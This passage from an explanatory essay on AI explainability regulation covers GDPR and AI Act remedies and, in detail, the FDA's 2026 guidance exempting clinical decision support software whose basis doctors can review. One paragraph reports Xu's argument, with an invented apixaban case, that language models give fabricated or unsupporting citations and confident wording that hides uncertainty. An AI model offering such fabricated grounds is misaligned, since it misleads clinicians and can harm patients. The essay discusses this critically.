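Even if CK had received and understood the explanation about her two moves on the first day, she would still have had to persuade somebody to change the decision. The credit agency could correct her score, but only the operator, which hadn't calculated it, could sign a phone contract with her. The GDPR gives her the right to human intervention and to contest the decision, but Article 22 sets no deadline for the review and doesn't require the company's reviewer to be independent.

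CK had a final court order, a lawyer and a court-appointed expert, but the City of Vienna still would not make the company comply. More than five years passed between the order and the Court of Justice's ruling, which only sent the case back to Vienna for a decision. A two-year contract at €10 a month costs €240 in total, so most people in her position would sensibly have given up and bought a prepaid card.

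Enforcement of the AI Act may be slow as well. The Future of Privacy Forum reports in *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) that several member states had not yet appointed all the authorities they need to supervise AI systems. Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation but no right to have the decision changed.

An invented example shows how much these other conditions matter. Suppose a credit agency's errors cause 100 people to be wrongly refused a phone contract, and explanations let 80 of them see the mistake. If one in eight of those 80 complains and half of the complaints succeed, five people get their contracts. If better explanations let all 100 see the mistake, about six would. If the explanations stayed the same but complaining were so quick and cheap that half of the 80 did it, 20 would.

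## The US rule that exempts medical software whose basis doctors can review

CK wanted reasons for a decision a company had already made. Under a US rule on medical software, comprehensibility matters earlier, because it helps determine whether a regulator examines a program before doctors use it. Software for diagnosing or treating patients normally counts as a medical device, which the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates and often reviews before sale. In the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, Congress exempted some programs that advise health professionals, provided the professionals can review the basis of the advice themselves.

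The idea came at least partly from industry. Al-Faruque (2023), in *Industry group petitions FDA to withdraw CDS guidance*, reports that the Clinical Decision Support Coalition asked the FDA not to regulate "suitably transparent" software, and went to Congress when the agency declined. The coalition argued that if doctors can see enough to reach their own conclusions, any mistakes they make are a matter of medical practice, which state boards oversee. The exemption thus moves responsibility from the regulator to the doctor, which is reasonable only if the doctor can use the information and actually looks at it.

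### Four conditions

FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets the Act. The FDA published this guidance on 6 January 2026 and replaced it on 29 January with a version that deletes a leftover reference to urgent decisions. The guidance is not binding, and developers may satisfy the Act in other ways. A program is exempt only if it meets all four of these criteria:

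1. It does not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns such as an electrocardiogram.
2. It works with medical information, such as symptoms, test results and clinical guidelines.
3. It supports a health professional with recommendations and does not replace or direct her judgement.
4. It enables her to review the basis of the recommendations independently, so that she doesn't rely primarily on them.

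The first criterion allows a single blood glucose result from a laboratory but not the stream of readings from a continuous glucose monitor. The X-ray models in the Michigan trial and the Swedish mammography software would also fail it, however good their explanations were. The third criterion excludes programs that advise patients. A patient may benefit if her doctor understands the advice, but the exemption does not depend on whether the patient understands it.

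### What the doctor must be able to review

To meet the fourth criterion, the FDA recommends that developers provide four kinds of information. They should state what the program is for, who should use it and for which patients. They should list the medical information the program needs and explain how to obtain it, why it is relevant and how good it has to be.

Software makers should also describe in plain language how they developed and tested the program, including the general approach, the data and the results of clinical studies. A doctor should be able to tell whether the data represent her patients, and whether the program is untested or unreliable for some of them.

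These three kinds of information are the same for every patient, so they can go in the labelling. The fourth has to be in the program's output because it consists of the relevant facts about the individual patient, along with anything unknown or doubtful, such as a missing test result.

Two of the FDA's examples show the boundary of the exemption. One program ranks approved chemotherapy drugs for a patient's type of cancer, and the other ranks authorised treatments for depression. Both take the diagnosis and demographic details from the patient's record and analyse the outcomes reported in a database of clinical studies.

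| | Chemotherapy program | Depression program |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose, users and patients | Stated, not urgent | Stated, not urgent |
| Inputs | Identified | Identified |
| Studies behind the ranking | Full reports, a summary of each study's strength, and how the developer chose them | No full reports |
| This patient | Closest matching studies, basis of the ranking, drug warnings | A ranked list without matching studies or warnings |
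| Result | Meets the fourth criterion | Is a device |

Suppose the chemotherapy program ranks drug A above drug B for a 74-year-old woman with kidney disease. Her oncologist opens the closest matching study and finds that it excluded people with kidney disease. The oncologist now has a reason to consider drug B without needing to know how the software searches its database. A psychiatrist using the depression program might face the same problem but would have only the list.

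The two programs could run on the same code. The developer of the depression program could probably meet the fourth criterion by adding the missing reports, matches and warnings, without changing how the program ranks treatments.

Another of the FDA's examples of software that doesn't qualify for the exemption is closer to a black box. It uses a woman's records and the radiologist's report to suggest follow-up options after her annual mammogram. The developer trained it on 100,000 cases from ten clinical sites, but the doctor can't tell exactly which information it uses, how the cases were spread across sites and ethnic groups, or which variables most influenced the recommendation.

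### Reviewable without being readable

The FDA requires developers to explain the basis of a recommendation however complex the software is, but it does not require an interpretable model. Its examples of acceptable approaches include machine learning. The developer of the mammogram program would have to disclose its inputs, data and key variables, but would not have to replace it with a points score, which Rudin's stronger rule might require.

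The neural network that gave the heart-failure patient a 34% risk of death could therefore come close to passing. Its developers could report that they trained it on 30,389 patients and that it ranks about 73% of pairs of patients correctly. For each patient, they could show which entries were missing and which factors most affected the score. The cardiologist could then review this information, although the network itself would remain unreadable.

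It is uncertain whether that would be enough. The FDA wants recommendations to rest on "well-understood and accepted sources", such as clinical guidelines and peer-reviewed research. The law firm Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that the agency does not address tools that rely on new kinds of data or proprietary algorithms.

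This standard combines evidence that a program performs well with grounds for the particular recommendation, two reasons for trust that people often treat as competing. Its weak point is that the FDA wants doctors to know which variables influenced a recommendation, but the guidance sets no test of whether the variables a developer names are the ones that did. The EU's Court of Justice at least requires companies to describe the procedure they "actually applied".

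Accurate disclosures can also leave the hardest step to the doctor. The developers of the pneumonia model could have truthfully said that all their patients were in hospital and that the model predicted deaths well. A doctor would still have had to work out that including only hospital patients made asthma look protective.

The basis a language model gives for its output may not exist. In *From “assistant” to “autonomous”*, Xu (2026) argues that such models can meet the wording of the fourth criterion but defeat its purpose. For example, a citation may be real but fail to support the claim, and confident wording can hide the model's uncertainty.

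Xu illustrates this with an invented patient who needs the blood thinner apixaban. The drug's label halves the dose for people who meet at least two of three conditions: being 80 or older, weighing 60 kg or less, and having a creatinine level (a measure of kidney function) of 1.5 mg/dL or more. The patient is 82, weighs 58 kg and has a creatinine level of 1.7 mg/dL, so she meets all three. The model recommends the full dose anyway, citing a guideline that doesn't exist. Her doctor, short of time, finds the rationale convincing and approves the dose, and she has a severe haemorrhage.

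Anyone with the real label could have found this error in a minute by comparing three numbers. So it matters a great deal that the doctor can read the source itself, because even a well-written summary is a poor replacement.

### Why urgent decisions fall outside

A program for urgent decisions fails the fourth criterion because the doctor probably won't have time to review the basis for its output. The FDA adds that automation bias increases when people have to act quickly. A program that detects sepsis or a stroke and sounds an alarm is therefore a device, even if it uses only three rules that any doctor knows.

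The guidance doesn't define "urgent" precisely. The FDA does not intend to regulate a program that predicts future cardiovascular events from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test, but it would regulate the same program if the prediction covered the next 24 hours. It is unclear whether the FDA would regulate a prediction for the next week. The physician Sumant Ranji, in *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM*, notes that the programs the FDA would not regulate include some that recommend antibiotics or intravenous fluids, which hospital patients can need urgently.

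MYCIN shows why time belongs in the test. It could display every rule it had used, but a consultation could take up to an hour, which is too long for a patient who is deteriorating quickly.

The FDA's evidence on automation bias is thin. *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), by another law firm, Cooley, notes that the agency cites only a 2004 aeronautics paper. Better evidence now exists, but it suggests that automation bias also occurs outside emergencies. In the Michigan trial, clinicians followed biased models while working through written cases online, with no patient in danger.

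### Whether doctors will look

The Act concerns what a developer intends the software to enable, so the developer doesn't have to show that doctors open the studies or that those who do make better decisions. The FDA says only that some developers may need to test usability. European device law has a similar gap, according to *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act*, because it depends on a program's intended purpose and not on how the program influences what doctors do.

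Reviewing the basis can take a lot of work. Suppose the chemotherapy ranking rests on 12 studies. Reading the full reports at 15 minutes each would take three hours. Reading a one-minute summary of each would take 12 minutes, or two minutes for just the two closest matches. A busy oncologist will probably read those two summaries at most, and a summary might not mention that a study excluded people with kidney disease.

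Doctors are more likely to check a recommendation that comes from a guideline. In another of the FDA's examples of exempt software, a program lists treatments for kidney failure and shows how the patient's details match the guideline's criteria. The doctor only has to compare a few facts, as with the apixaban label.

Direct evidence on how often doctors read such material is hard to find. The fact-checking experiment by Warren and colleagues is only a rough guide, because it tested lay people and put the documents on the same screen.

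Another US rule, finalised in late 2023, requires developers of certified electronic health records to disclose 31 facts about each predictive tool, including its training data and how they tested it. In January 2026, the government proposed to "fully remove" these disclosures, according to *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* from ASTP/ONC, the federal office for health information technology. The Regulatory Review's *The Governance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026) reports that the government's reasons included a lack of demonstrated clinical utility. The proposal was still not final in August 2026.

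Michael Craige, the company founder who wrote that article, replies that hospitals' buyers and quality committees needed the disclosures to compare products and audit those already in use, and that bedside clinicians were never their main audience.

That is a good argument, and it applies to the FDA's fourth criterion too. A hospital committee can check once whether a program's data resemble the hospital's patients, and it has more time than a doctor and possibly a statistician. The doctor is needed only to judge whether a recommendation suits a particular patient, such as a woman with kidney disease, yet the FDA expects each doctor to be able to do both.

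### Too strict in 2022, too loose in 2026

The 2026 guidance replaced a stricter version from September 2022.

| | 2022 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Only one recommendation | Device | Device, but the FDA will not enforce the rules if only one option is clinically appropriate |
| Risk score for a disease | Device | The FDA will not enforce the rules for some scores |
| Urgent decisions | Device, under the third and fourth criteria | Still a device, with the reasoning now mainly under the fourth |
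| Account of the method | A summary of the logic or methods | A summary of the general approach, which could include the logic or methods |

In 2022 the FDA argued that doctors are more likely to accept a single answer than to choose carefully from a list, but it has now dropped that argument. The change may do little harm, since a hurried doctor can take the first item on a ranked list. Requiring a list was also awkward when only one treatment was appropriate, as Covington notes.

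Developers had other complaints. In *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, the lawyers Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) describe the 2022 disclosure requirements as "virtually impossible to meet", partly because companies wanted to protect proprietary methods. In February 2023, the Clinical Decision Support Coalition petitioned the FDA to withdraw the guidance, arguing that it went beyond the Act. According to MedTech Dive, the coalition also wanted the agency to stop treating software as a device just because a decision was urgent. But Bayesian Health, which makes sepsis software, and the Mayo Clinic had welcomed the guidance's clarity.

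In *New FDA Policies Could Limit the Full Value of AI in Medicine* (2025), Scott Gottlieb, who headed the FDA from 2017 to 2019, warns that makers of electronic record systems may leave out useful AI tools to avoid having their products regulated as devices. He wants the FDA to exempt tools that inform doctors without deciding for them, provided the tools meet standards for design and validation, and then to check from real use that they improve decisions. The fourth criterion does not require evidence of such improvement.

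Goodman and Morgan (2026), in *After FDA’s pivot on clinical AI, we need AI safety research*, expect that under the 2026 version many generative tools will reach patients before anyone has tested them properly. Previously, these tools would probably have needed FDA approval. They argue that making the output explainable and traceable is not enough, and that researchers also need to find out how much information doctors can use, when they need it, and whether a long list of diagnoses helps or leads to unnecessary tests. Ranji adds that doctors who rely on such programs for routine work may lose skills, which would also make them worse at reviewing the programs' advice.

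Gonzalez and Newberger welcome the more general disclosures but ask whether the FDA has put innovation ahead of safety, since a poorly validated risk score can harm patients. They also note that the agency can withdraw its promise not to enforce the rules. The Act has not changed, so a developer who relies on that promise has less protection than one whose program is exempt.

The wording may matter less in hospitals than either side assumes. *Bridging the gap*, a viewpoint in *The Lancet Digital Health*, says hospitals know that some of their software falls under FDA oversight, but unclear rules and light enforcement let them keep using it. The guidance gives no specific rules for generative AI. In August 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI and asked for comments on how to assess and monitor them.

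Regulation does not guarantee good evidence either. Craige reports that randomised trials supported fewer than 2% of the AI devices the FDA had authorised by the end of 2025. Craige also reports that most of the public summaries for one common route to clearance lack details of study design, sample size and patients' demographics. A doctor could therefore learn more about the data behind an exempt program, if its developer follows the FDA's advice, than about the data behind some devices the FDA has cleared.
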